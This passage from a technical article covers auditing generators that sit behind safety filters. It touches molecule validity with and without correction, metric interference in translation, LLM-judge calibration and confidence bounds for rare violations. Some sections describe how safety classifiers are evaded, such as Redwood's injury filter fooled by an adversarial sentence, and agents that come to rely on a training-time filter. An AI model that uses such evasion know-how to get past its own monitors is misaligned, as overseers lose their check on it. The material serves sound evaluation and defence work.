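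Jo, Lee and Hwang defined the convention precisely in *Score-based Generative Modeling of Graphs via the System of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2022). They introduced GDSS, a program that gradually turns random noise into a molecule. Their main validity measure is "validity w/o correction", the fraction of molecules that are valid "without valency correction or edge resampling". This definition excludes both repair after generation, as in MoFlow, and the rejection of individual bonds, as in GraphAF.

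They compared GDSS with earlier programs, taking the GraphAF and GraphDF validity figures from the original papers:

| Program | ZINC250k, with correction | ZINC250k, without correction | QM9, without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphEBM | 99.96% | 5.29% | 8.22% |
| MoFlow | 100% | 63.11% | 91.36% |
| GraphAF | 100% | 68% | 67% |
| EDP-GNN | 100% | 82.97% | 47.52% |
| GraphDF | 100% | 89.03% | 82.67% |
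| GDSS | 100% | 97.01% | 95.72% |

On ZINC250k, the models' validity rates are nearly equal with correction but range from 5% to 97% without it. About 95% of GraphEBM's molecules needed repair, so its 99.96% validity rate after correction mostly measures the repair routine.

The uncorrected rate also depends on the task. MoFlow's rate is 44 percentage points higher than EDP-GNN's on QM9, whose molecules have at most nine non-hydrogen atoms, but 20 points lower on ZINC250k, whose molecules have up to 38. An uncorrected rate measured on one set of requests may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on another.

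### What else can move the uncorrected rate

Two papers can both switch off enforcement and still apply different validity tests. GraphAF and GraphDF originally used a valency rule that ignored electric charge, which affects how many bonds an atom can form. A positively charged nitrogen atom, for example, can have four bonds instead of three. Jo and colleagues allowed charged atoms because the training molecules contain them, and they built versions of GraphAF and GraphDF that did the same. On QM9, GraphDF's uncorrected validity was 82.67% in the original paper and 93.88% in the new version, while GraphAF's was 67% and 74.43%. On ZINC250k, both differences were below two percentage points. Some of the QM9 gap may be chance, since GraphDF's new figure had a standard deviation of 4.76 points across three runs.

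Sampling settings can matter even more. GDSS turns noise into a molecule in many small steps, which a procedure called a solver computes. Without valency correction, its validity on ZINC250k was 15.92% with the simplest solver and 97.01% with the best one, which took about twice as long. The best solver adjusts the unfinished molecule at each step using the network's estimates. It applies no chemical rule, so it counts as part of the generator. A developer who downloaded the model and used the simplest solver would get a very different unenforced rate from the one in the main table, so a report needs to state the sampling settings too.

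### A recent paper with one validity column

Newer work doesn't always label the two rates separately. *Flowette*, a 2026 molecule generator, finishes by pruning bonds. If an atom has too many, the program removes its highest-order bond (a triple bond before a double one) and repeats this until no violation remains.

The "Valid" column of its comparison table lists Flowette at 99.81% on QM9 and 99.90% on ZINC250k, GDSS at 95.72% and 97.01%, and EDP-GNN at 47.52% and 82.97%. The GDSS and EDP-GNN figures are those that Jo and colleagues obtained without correction. If Flowette's figures describe pruned molecules, the column compares Flowette's output after repair with that of other models before repair.

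The Flowette paper doesn't make clear whether it measured validity before or after pruning. It defines validity as the share of generated molecules that pass a check in RDKit, a standard chemistry library. The paper describes pruning as one of the steps that produce the final molecule, which suggests that the check came afterward. But a version of Flowette trained without its extra loss terms scored only 69% on QM9, which the paper explains by saying that small errors can push an atom over its bond limit. Pruning should have removed those errors, which suggests that the check came first, at least in that experiment. Reporting separate figures for molecules before and after pruning would settle the question.

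The ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, also show how much training can help. Without the penalty for excess bonds, validity fell from 99.8% to 76.0% on QM9 and from 99.9% to 88.0% on ZINC250k. If these figures were measured without pruning, most of Flowette's high validity comes from the generator. If they were measured with pruning, the rates without it could be even lower.

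### A low unenforced rate is not always a defect

Invalid outputs waste little time if the generator and filter are both fast. Jo and colleagues timed how long each program took to generate 10,000 molecules on ZINC250k. MoFlow took about 25 seconds and GDSS about 2,020. If a chemist discarded the invalid molecules, MoFlow would supply roughly 260 valid ones per second and GDSS about 5, despite MoFlow's much lower validity.

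Validity also doesn't measure the quality of the molecules. Jo and colleagues compared each program's molecules with the training set using the Fréchet ChemNet Distance, on which lower scores mean a closer match. On ZINC250k, GDSS scored 14.7, MoFlow 20.9 and GraphDF 34.2, even though GraphDF's uncorrected validity was 26 points higher than MoFlow's. On QM9, EDP-GNN had the best score, although less than half of its molecules were valid.

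*Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models* (Skinnider, 2024) compares language models trained on two notations for writing molecules as text. Models trained on SMILES sometimes write strings that don't correspond to any molecule. SELFIES is designed so that every string decodes to a valid molecule. Skinnider found that, after discarding invalid outputs, the SMILES models matched the training molecules better than the SELFIES models did.

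His explanation is that the model tends to give invalid strings a low probability, so discarding them removes many of its worst guesses. A notation that forces every string to be valid turns those guesses into real but unrepresentative molecules and biases the structures the model produces. The finding concerns chemical language models and may not carry over to other fields, but it means that a table ranking generators by unenforced validity alone could put the less useful one first.

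### Models trained behind a filter

The filter discussed so far acts only when the model is in use. In reinforcement learning, where a model, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards, developers sometimes keep a filter on during training as well. This filter, which control engineers call run-time assurance, prevents crashes by replacing the agent's unsafe actions.

An agent trained with a filter may never experience the results of its own mistakes. If the filter steers a spacecraft away from every collision, and the reward doesn't distinguish the agent's actions from the filter's, the agent has little reason to learn to avoid collisions itself. It could have a perfect safety record in training and crash as soon as someone removes the filter.

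Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents come to depend on a safety filter used in training, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents with several kinds of run-time assurance, and others without any, then evaluated them with the filter removed. Some but not all of the agents had become dependent on the filter. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent that trained safely will be safe without the filter, and has to test it with the filter off.

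Molecule generators also need a new filter-off run after any further training, because that training changes the generator. After its initial training, GraphAF used reinforcement learning to favor molecules with particular chemical properties. The bond check stayed on throughout, and each bond that broke the rule reduced the reward slightly. That penalty should make violations less frequent, but training for unusual properties could have the opposite effect. The only validity reported for the tuned model is 100%. The earlier 68% was measured before tuning, so it doesn't show how the tuned model would perform without the check.

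### A small model with a filter against a large one without

Results tables sometimes compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, as Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) do in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*. Their method, PALLA, builds a filter from a model's own mistakes. For programs in TypeScript, they took 500 samples from a model and ran the compiler, the software that translates a program into a form that can run, to find the ones that failed. They grouped the failures by type and had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, write short functions that recognise each type from the beginning of an output. When the model writes a new program, the system runs these functions on the unfinished text and starts again as soon as one detects an error.

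With 132 such functions, Qwen2.5-1.5B performed about as well on TypeScript as Llama3.1-8B did without any. Qwen has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and Llama has 8 billion. The result is useful, but it answers only one of the questions that a reader might have about the two models:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen without filter, Llama without filter | Which model is better unaided? |
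| Qwen with filter, Qwen without filter | How much does the filter help Qwen? |
| Qwen with filter, Llama without filter | Can a filter make up for the smaller model? |
| Qwen with filter, Llama with filter | Which model is better when both have filters? |

The headline result, in the third row, doesn't show that Qwen is as good at TypeScript as Llama, because the filter accounts for part of Qwen's result. Kim and colleagues also built filters for Llama, which significantly raised the share of its programs that compiled. Llama would probably still be ahead if both models had filters.

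The comparison also needs a column for computation. Filtering increased the number of tokens Qwen generated per finished program by 914%, to about ten times the original. If computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, and the two models write programs of similar length, filtered Qwen uses about 1.9 times as much computation as unfiltered Llama (1.5 × 10.1 / 8). Qwen could still be the better choice for someone whose computer doesn't have enough memory for Llama.

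Because a program that compiles can still give the wrong answer, Kim and colleagues also counted how many of 50 programming tasks Qwen solved at least once in ten attempts. The number rose from 16 to 29 with the filter, so the gain was not limited to trivial programs that compile.

Filtered outputs alone can also misrepresent a model's weaknesses. Before filtering, 260 of 500 TypeScript samples from Qwen failed with the same syntax error. After the first round of filter building, only 7 did, while another type of error rose from 23 to 51. A developer who examined only the filtered outputs to plan further training would hardly notice Qwen's most common mistake.

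Using one filter for both models would not make the comparison fair either. One function in Qwen's filter rejects any output that starts with blank space, because such outputs from Qwen are nearly always empty. Gemma3-12B, another model in the study, often puts a blank line before a correct program, so the same function would reject most of its correct programs. Gemma also had little need for a filter, since its programs compiled 95% of the time without one. That left only 25 failures to build a filter from, and the resulting filter brought no significant improvement.

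## Check released outputs with a test the filter did not use

Running a model with its filter off shows what the generator does unaided, but not how good the released outputs are. The filter can't measure that either, because it has already accepted every one of them, including any violations it missed. A score based on the checkers' own votes would have given Watts and Sokol's password chatbot 100%, even though it released 32 unsafe replies.

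Running the same filter again doesn't help much. A rule-based filter will return the same verdicts, while one built on a language model may change a few because its answers are partly random. Those changes mostly measure how consistent the filter is.

The enforced rate needs an independent check, for example by a person, a laboratory test or another AI model. The check should test the requirement, not just the rule the filter enforces.

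### How to audit a filter

An audit needs samples of both the released and the rejected outputs:

1. Choose a period and keep the generator and filter unchanged throughout. Save every attempt, including the rejected ones.
2. Draw a random sample of released outputs and another of rejected outputs.
3. Mix the two samples, so that graders can't tell which outputs the filter accepted.
4. Grade every sampled output with the independent check.
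5. Scale the results up to the total numbers of released and rejected outputs.

User complaints can't replace the random sample, because users report only the violations they notice and care about.

Suppose the system from the example of 1,000 requests runs for a month and makes 100,000 attempts. The auditor grades 1,000 of the released outputs and 500 of the rejected ones:

| Group | Outputs | Graded | Violations found | Estimated violations | Estimated conforming outputs |
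|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 88,700 | 1,000 | 6 | 532 | 88,168 |
| Rejected | 11,300 | 500 | 420 | 9,492 | 1,808 |

The enforced rate is 99.4%, since 6 of the 1,000 graded releases were violations. The other two rates need both rows of the table:

Miss rate = 532 / (532 + 9,492) = 5.3%

False-rejection rate = 1,808 / (1,808 + 88,168) = 2.0%

Without the rejected sample, the auditor would know that 0.6% of released outputs were violations but not whether the filter had lowered that rate. The generator might produce violations only 0.6% of the time, and the filter might catch none of them.

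The miss rate is the least certain of these figures because it depends on only six violations. The 95% confidence interval for the released violation rate is about 0.2% to 1.3%, which corresponds to a miss rate of 2% to 11%. The false-rejection rate depends on 80 conforming outputs in the rejected sample, so its interval is much narrower, about 1.6% to 2.4%.

An auditor can find more violations for the same effort by grading a larger share of the outputs that the filter only just accepted. If the auditor grades 10% of those and 1% of the rest, each violation found counts as 10 if it was among the narrowly accepted outputs and as 100 otherwise. The estimate is still unbiased as long as every released output had some chance of being selected.

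### How shared metrics inflate scores in machine translation

A test similar to the filter may not be an independent check. The best evidence comes from machine translation, where developers often generate many translations of a sentence and use an automatic metric to choose one.

A common method is minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system draws a set of candidate translations, uses the metric to score each one against all the others as if they were reference translations, and releases the candidate with the highest average score. A simpler method, quality-estimation decoding, releases the candidate that scores best on a metric that needs only the source sentence and the translation. The usual baseline is greedy decoding, which takes the model's most probable token at each step and uses no metric.

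*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested how much such choices inflate scores. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 128 candidate translations of each source text, in 14 language pairs. The researchers chose translations with one metric at a time and scored those translations with every metric. Of the four metrics below, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL are neural networks that score translations, MetricX-QE is a version of MetricX that needs no reference translation, and chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference. For MetricX, lower scores are better.

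| Metric used to choose | MetricX score | XCOMET-XXL score | chrF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

On each of the three metrics with its own column, the translations selected using that metric scored best. Translations selected using one neural metric also scored better than greedy translations on the other neural metrics. A developer who selected translations with MetricX and then graded them with XCOMET-XXL would see a 3.2-point improvement, even though XCOMET-XXL was not used in the selection.

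Human raters did not see the same improvement. The researchers sampled 400 source texts for each of six language pairs and had raters mark the errors in each translation. One rater scored all the translations of a given text. Translations chosen with a single metric were generally no better than greedy ones, and in four cases they were significantly worse, including the Chinese-to-English translations chosen with MetricX.

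Two metrics can make the same mistake. In one Chinese text, a buyer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Selection with MetricX and with XCOMET-XXL led to the same translation, in which the seller has run out of stock. The human rater gave this translation 10 penalty points for accuracy and the greedy translation none, but both metrics scored the greedy one lower. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that metrics may give fluent translations higher scores even when they are wrong.

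Some earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues think these gains may have shrunk because recent models already write fluently. They also found that choosing by average rank across several metrics produced translations that people rated significantly better than those from greedy decoding. But a developer who uses that method can no longer use those metrics as independent checks.

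Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference, which means using the same or related metrics to develop and evaluate a system. They drew 20 candidates per sentence from the translation model Tower-v2-7B and compared individual English-to-Chinese translations. When they used the neural metric COMET to choose among the candidates, translations whose chrF score was no better than the greedy translation's still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Without interference, a gain of that size between two systems would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system 95% of the time.

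Language models used as judges have the same problem. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a language model built to grade text, to choose Chinese-to-English translations. The average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

Training can also cause interference. The researchers used each of three metrics to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, then trained a copy of a small model on each selection. On each metric, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest. Training on selected data also gave better scores than training on random data on nearly all the metrics, so the improvement was probably real, but the scores didn't show which selection was best. A developer who trains a generator on outputs that the filter accepted should therefore avoid grading the new generator with that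 filter, even in a run with the filter turned off.

Pombal and colleagues propose a statistical correction, MINTADJUST. It estimates how the interfering metric normally relates to a set of other metrics, using translations that the interfering metric did not influence, and then predicts what that metric would have scored without interference. On a 2024 test set with human ratings, MINTADJUST ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics in most language pairs. The correction needs several other metrics that are less affected by the interference, which many safety filters don't have.

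Selecting the best of 20 or 128 candidates, as in these experiments, probably distorts scores more than rejecting only the worst tenth. Still, a safety classifier and an AI judge trained on the same examples could easily overlook the same violations. Using the available test least similar to the filter reduces this risk, but that test may be a poor one. In Kovacs and colleagues' human study, chrF had a rank correlation of 0.04 with human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations, compared with 0.34 for the neural metric XCOMET-XL. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the test agrees with people on the outputs being checked.

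### Test how far the result depends on the judge

If human grading is too expensive, an auditor can measure how much the result changes with a different AI judge. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, did this in a study of whether language models follow published rules, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. They sent each model four prompts per rule, ranging from a direct request to an adversarial one, and a judge labeled each response as compliant, marginal or a violation. The compliance score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to rules worded as strict requirements.

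No model in the study served as both judge and target. Claude Opus 4.5 gave all the main verdicts, and a separate panel of models from three providers decided which rules to include. But two of the targets, Haiku and Sonnet, were also Claude models, so the judge might have favored them.

Rhodes and Singer had saved every response, so they could grade the same text again without querying the targets. They re-scored 1,732 responses with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 940 with GPT-5.4. Compared with Claude, the main judge, Gemini's scores were 0.037 higher on average and GPT-5.4's were 0.098 lower. The score of one target, Gemma 2 9B, varied by 0.216 depending on the judge. The two additional judges ranked the targets identically, and their ranking differed from Claude's only in the order of two targets that were 0.02 apart.

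Individual violation rates varied widely with the judge. GPT-4o broke the strict rules in OpenAI's specification 35.0% of the time with Claude as the judge, 22.5% with Gemini and 42.5% with GPT-5.4. Rhodes and Singer had required that a score move by less than 0.05 when the judge changed. Most targets failed that test, so they base their claims on the ranking and report each absolute score with its range across judges.

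To look for favoritism, they measured how much each target's score changed under the two other judges, relative to the average change across all targets. This separates a judge that is strict with everyone from one that favors particular models. If Claude had inflated the scores of other Claude models, those scores should have fallen relative to the rest. Haiku's relative score rose by 0.008 under both judges, while Sonnet's fell by 0.017 under one and rose by 0.045 under the other, so there is little sign of favoritism.

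Agreement among the three judges doesn't show that they are right, since they could all miss the same violations. In the study's blinded human check, one expert reviewed 60 items, but this tested whether the researchers had chosen and worded the rules correctly, not whether the judges' verdicts on responses were right. The ranking is therefore better supported than any of the violation rates, but a filter audit usually needs a rate.

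### When the audit finds no failures

If an audit finds no violations in 2,000 released outputs, the observed rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. The textbook margin of error doesn't show how much higher, because it comes out as plus or minus 0%.

The right calculation asks how high the true rate could be before a clean sample became unlikely. If the true rate is p and the n cases are independent, the chance of finding no violations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

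(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an auditor checks 2,000 outputs and finds no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The auditor needs 3,000 clean outputs to support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of outputs are violations, and 30,000 to support a claim of fewer than 0.01%.

The same reasoning gives upper bounds when the audit does find violations:

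| Violations found | 95% upper bound | With n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.15% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.24% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.31% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 0.53% |

These bounds assume independent cases, but several outputs for the same prompt are not independent. A prompt that produces one safe answer will probably produce more. If the 2,000 outputs are 10 answers to each of 200 prompts, the sample may contain little more information than 200 independent cases, which would raise the upper bound to 1.5%.

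Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they always get the same verdict. With m answers per prompt, the effective sample size is roughly:

Effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 2,000 outputs provide about as much information as 364 independent ones, and the upper bound is 0.8%. You can't estimate ρ from an audit that finds no violations, so the cautious choice is to use the number of prompts as n. Grading one answer to each of 2,000 prompts is usually better than grading 10 answers to each of 200.

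If the audit found violations, the auditor can use a bootstrap to calculate the interval. The auditor draws prompts at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the answers to each prompt together. The auditor then recalculates the rate for thousands of draws and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. A bootstrap doesn't work for a sample with no violations, because every draw gives a rate of zero.

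### A filter near the limit of measurement

An experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, shows how much data it takes to measure a very low rate. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built to continue stories without injuring any characters. The generator, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier then judged whether the new sentence introduced or worsened an injury, and the system drew new sentences until the classifier accepted one.

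The researchers set the classifier to reject anything remotely suspicious. It rejected about a third of the proposed sentences. Only 2.4% of all proposed sentences contained an injury, so most of the rejected ones were harmless. Human raters found that this strictness barely affected the quality of the stories.

For the audit, contractors labeled 100,033 new sentences, whether or not the classifier would have accepted them. Two people labeled each sentence, and a third settled any disagreement. They found 2,447 sentences with injuries, of which the first version of the classifier had missed 2 (0.08%). Ziegler and colleagues estimated that filtering had reduced the rate of injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, which they describe as near the limit of what they could measure.

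Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. If the filter accepted two-thirds of the test sentences, about 67,000, then 2 missed injuries are a rate of 0.003%. Using the table above, the upper bound is 6.3/67,000, or 0.009%, three times the estimate. Even with no missed injuries, the upper bound would have been 0.0045%.

The researchers trained three more versions of the classifier on adversarial examples, which are sentences written to fool it. All four versions missed either 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injuries, a difference that could easily be chance, so it was impossible to tell whether the later versions were better.

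The labels may also have been wrong. If the classifier and the contractors missed the same injury, the audit counted that sentence as safe. The filter did not use the contractors' test labels, but the classifier had learned from earlier labels based on much the same definition of an injury, so it may have made some of the same mistakes as the contractors.

Random sampling also doesn't measure how well the filter resists people who try to defeat it. A contractor working without special tools needed 20 minutes on average to write an injury that the first classifier accepted. In one example that got past it, a character tells another to look at his hand and adds, "It's your only one!" Adversarial training raised the average time to 44 minutes, an improvement that the random sample didn't detect. A determined person may therefore be able to beat a filter within an hour even if its rate on ordinary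 stories is 0.003%.

### Correct for the grader's mistakes

The independent check makes mistakes too, and even a small false-alarm rate matters a great deal when real violations are rare. Suppose 0.5% of released outputs are violations. The grader catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the conforming outputs. The share it flags is:

0.5% × 90% + 99.5% × 1% = 1.445%

The audit would therefore report a violation rate of about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. Applied to violations, it is:

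True rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example:

(1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.5%

The same grader can give a nearly correct violation rate for the generator and a badly wrong one for the filtered system. If the generator's unenforced violation rate is 10%, the grader flags 9.9% of its outputs. If the filtered system's true rate is 0.5%, the grader flags 1.4%. The uncorrected figures therefore suggest that the filter cut violations about sevenfold, when it actually cut them twentyfold. This grader overestimates any violation rate below 9.1% and underestimates any rate above it.

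The correction needs the grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate, which the auditor estimates from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both people and the grader have labeled. Those estimates are uncertain, and the confidence interval has to include that uncertainty. If v is the corrected violation rate, f the flagged rate, c the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate, the standard error is approximately:

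√[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − v)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + v² × c(1 − c)/m₁ ] / (c − a)

Here n is the number of outputs in the audit, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of conforming and violating outputs in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more reliable in small samples.

Suppose the audit covers 10,000 outputs, and the calibration set has 2,000 conforming outputs and 500 violations. The corrected rate is 0.5%, with a margin of error of 0.55 percentage points, so the data are compatible with any rate from zero to about 1%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which is estimated from about 20 false alarms. Grading a million more outputs with the same AI judge would reduce the margin only to about 0.49 points, while labeling 20,000 conforming outputs instead of 2,000 would reduce it to about 0.31.

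Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, for example 10 outputs of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. When violations are rare, almost all the labels should go to conforming outputs.

When violations are rare, it is often easier to have people recheck every output the grader flags. In 10,000 outputs, this grader would flag about 145, of which 45 would be real violations. Dividing 45 by the catch rate of 90% gives 50 violations, or 0.5% of the outputs. Rechecking removes the false alarms, so the auditor only needs to know the catch rate.

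But filtering can change the catch rate. The violations in released outputs are those the filter missed, so they may be unusually subtle. A grader that catches 90% of ordinary violations might catch only half of these. It would then flag 1.245% of the released outputs, and the correction, still using 90%, would give a violation rate of 0.28% instead of the true 0.5%. Lee and colleagues show that their method remains unbiased under some differences between the calibration set and the audited outputs, but the formula still requires the grader's error rates to be the same in both. The auditor should therefore include as many violations that got past the filter as possible when estimating the catch rate.

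The same problem affects comparisons between models. In Rhodes and Singer's study, the judges agreed on 84% of verdicts for the Claude models but only 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that a judge's error rates depend on whose answers it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one calibration set for several models unless the evaluator can justify it. When two models are nearly tied, a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead. The paper also recommends that evaluators state whether scores are raw or corrected, how they calibrated the judge, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. Comparing a filtered system's enforced and unenforced rates likewise requires a separate calibration for each.

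## Calculate how filter errors and retries set the released rate

A developer can estimate the filter's miss rate and false-rejection rate by auditing released and rejected outputs. With these estimates and the generator's violation rate, the developer can predict how many violations the system will release, how many attempts it will make and how many requests it will leave unanswered. The developer can also predict the effect of a stricter filter or a higher attempt limit before building either.

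### Formulas for requests that are all alike

Let p be the share of attempts that violate the requirement, m the miss rate, f the false-rejection rate and k the attempt limit. Each attempt ends in one of four ways. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, p was 10%, m was 5%, f was 2% and k was 3:

| Outcome of an attempt | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Violates, filter rejects it | p(1 − m) | 9.5% |
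| Violates, filter accepts it | pm | 0.5% |
| Conforms, filter rejects it | (1 − p)f | 1.8% |
| Conforms, filter accepts it | (1 − p)(1 − f) | 88.2% |

The probability of rejection, r, is the sum of the two rejected outcomes:

r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = 0.095 + 0.018 = 0.113

The system makes a second attempt with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on. A request goes unanswered only if the filter rejects all k attempts:

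Unanswered share = r^k = 0.113³ = 0.14%

Mean number of attempts = 1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1) = (1 − r^k)/(1 − r) = 1.13

Every attempt has probability pm of releasing a violation and probability 1 − r of releasing something, so:

Violating share of released outputs = pm/(1 − r) = 0.005/0.887 = 0.56%

The attempt limit doesn't appear in the last formula. Raising the limit adds violations and good answers in the same proportion, so 0.56% of released answers are violations whether the system allows one attempt or a hundred. The only benefit of a higher limit is that more requests get an answer.

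The three inputs have quite different effects:

| Change to the example | Violating share of released outputs | Unanswered | Mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56% | 0.14% | 1.13 |
| Miss rate doubles to 10% | 1.12% | 0.13% | 1.12 |
| Violation rate doubles to 20% | 1.26% | 0.87% | 1.25 |
| False-rejection rate rises tenfold to 20% | 0.69% | 2.08% | 1.35 |

A filter that rejects too many good outputs mainly wastes attempts and leaves requests unanswered. Violations that the filter misses reach users and barely change the usage figures that a developer normally watches.

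### Retries concentrate on hard requests

Real requests are rarely all equally hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a test of 128 mathematics problems in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

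An example shows how this affects the released rate. The filter and the 10% average violation rate stay the same, but the requests now fall into two groups. On 90% of requests the generator violates the requirement 1% of the time, and on the other 10% it does so 91% of the time.

| Attempt limit | Requests answered | Violating share of released outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 0.56% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 1.32% |
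| 10 | 97.6% | 2.70% |
| None | 100% | 3.45% |

The result with one attempt is the same as before, but with no limit on attempts the violating share is six times as high for the same generator and filter.

The reason becomes clear if we follow 1,000 requests through three rounds:

| Round | Requests entering | Hard requests among them | Outputs released | Violations released | Violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
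| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 887 | 5.0 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 113 | 77% | 37 | 4.0 | 10.6% |
| 3 | 76 | 99% | 11 | 3.4 | 31.7% |

Easy requests nearly always succeed on the first attempt and are not retried. The retried requests are mostly hard ones, on which the generator keeps producing violations, and the filter has a 5% chance of missing each violation. With no retry limit, a hard request takes 7.5 attempts on average, and 34% of the answers released to hard requests are violations. In the most extreme case, 90% of requests would never lead to a violation and 10% always would. If the filter's misses were independent from one attempt to the next, unlimited retries would then eventually release a violation for every request in that 10%.

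For mixed requests, it is wrong to put the average p into the formulas. The developer has to calculate the released violations and the released outputs for each group, average each over all requests, and only then divide:

Violating share = average of [pm(1 − r^k)/(1 − r)] / average of [1 − r^k]

A developer who doesn't know the groups can find out whether they exist by recording the rejection rate in each round. If all requests were alike, the rate would stay at 11.3%. In the mixed example, it rises from 11.3% in the first round to 67% in the second and 86% in the third. The unanswered share also suggests that the groups exist, because it is 6.5% rather than the 0.14% predicted by the simple formula.

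The miss rate can also vary between requests. Iyengar found that a language model that checked software fixes was more lenient on easy problems. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, he predicted the benefit of using nine judges' votes instead of one by applying the same average error rate to every question. With 64 candidate answers per question, he predicted a gain of 10.0 percentage points, but the actual gain was 4.8.

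### How factories handle rejected batches

Manufacturers calculate a similar figure, called average outgoing quality, when they use acceptance sampling. An inspector tests a few items from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. In the usual version of the calculation, workers then inspect every item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. If p is the share of defective items, P the chance that a batch passes, N the batch size and n the sample size, then:

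Average outgoing quality = p × P × (N − n)/N

Suppose an inspector samples 50 items from each batch of 1,000, accepts the batch if the sample has no defects, and otherwise inspects the whole batch. If 0.5% of items are defective, the outgoing defect rate is about 0.4%. It peaks at about 0.7% when 2% of items are defective, then falls below 0.1% when 10% are defective, because nearly every batch fails and gets a full inspection.

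A filter-and-resample system replaces a rejected output with another draw from the same generator, so its released violation rate keeps rising as the generator gets worse instead of peaking. With the example's filter, the rate is 0.56% when p is 10%, 4.9% when p is 50% and 34% when p is 91%. Sending a rejected request to a person or to a much better model would be closer to what the factory does.

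### Programs that pass weak tests

The same effect appears in real data from models that write programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The filter was the few unit tests that come with each problem, which run the program on sample inputs and check the results. The independent check was HumanEval+, which adds many more tests for the same problems. One program that passed the filter was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list. It also rounded them down to whole numbers, an error the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

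Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 programs per problem from most models and simulated a system that kept trying until one passed. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. The models solved most problems either nearly always or hardly ever, so later attempts went mainly to the problems they hardly ever solved, where a passing program was likely to be wrong. The increase was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

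They also model the process with easy and hard tasks, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The program is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of tasks, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The filter accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The formula for mixed requests then gives the
share of accepted programs that are wrong as 16.5% when one attempt is allowed, 23.9% when three are allowed and 28.4% when there is no limit.

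Retries therefore can't always make a weak model as good as a strong one. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct even with unlimited attempts, it will never match a model that gets 85% right on its first try. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that couldn't match GPT-4o's first-try accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

The best attempt limit depends on how much harm a wrong output does. Another round is worthwhile only if the correct outputs it adds do more good than the added violations do harm. In the mixed example above, the second round releases 8.4 correct outputs for every violation and the third releases 2.2. If a violation does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should stop after one attempt. If it does five times as much, the system should stop after two. Stroebl and colleagues made the same comparison with real programs, leaving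 out the cost of computing time. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. When the harm was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model.

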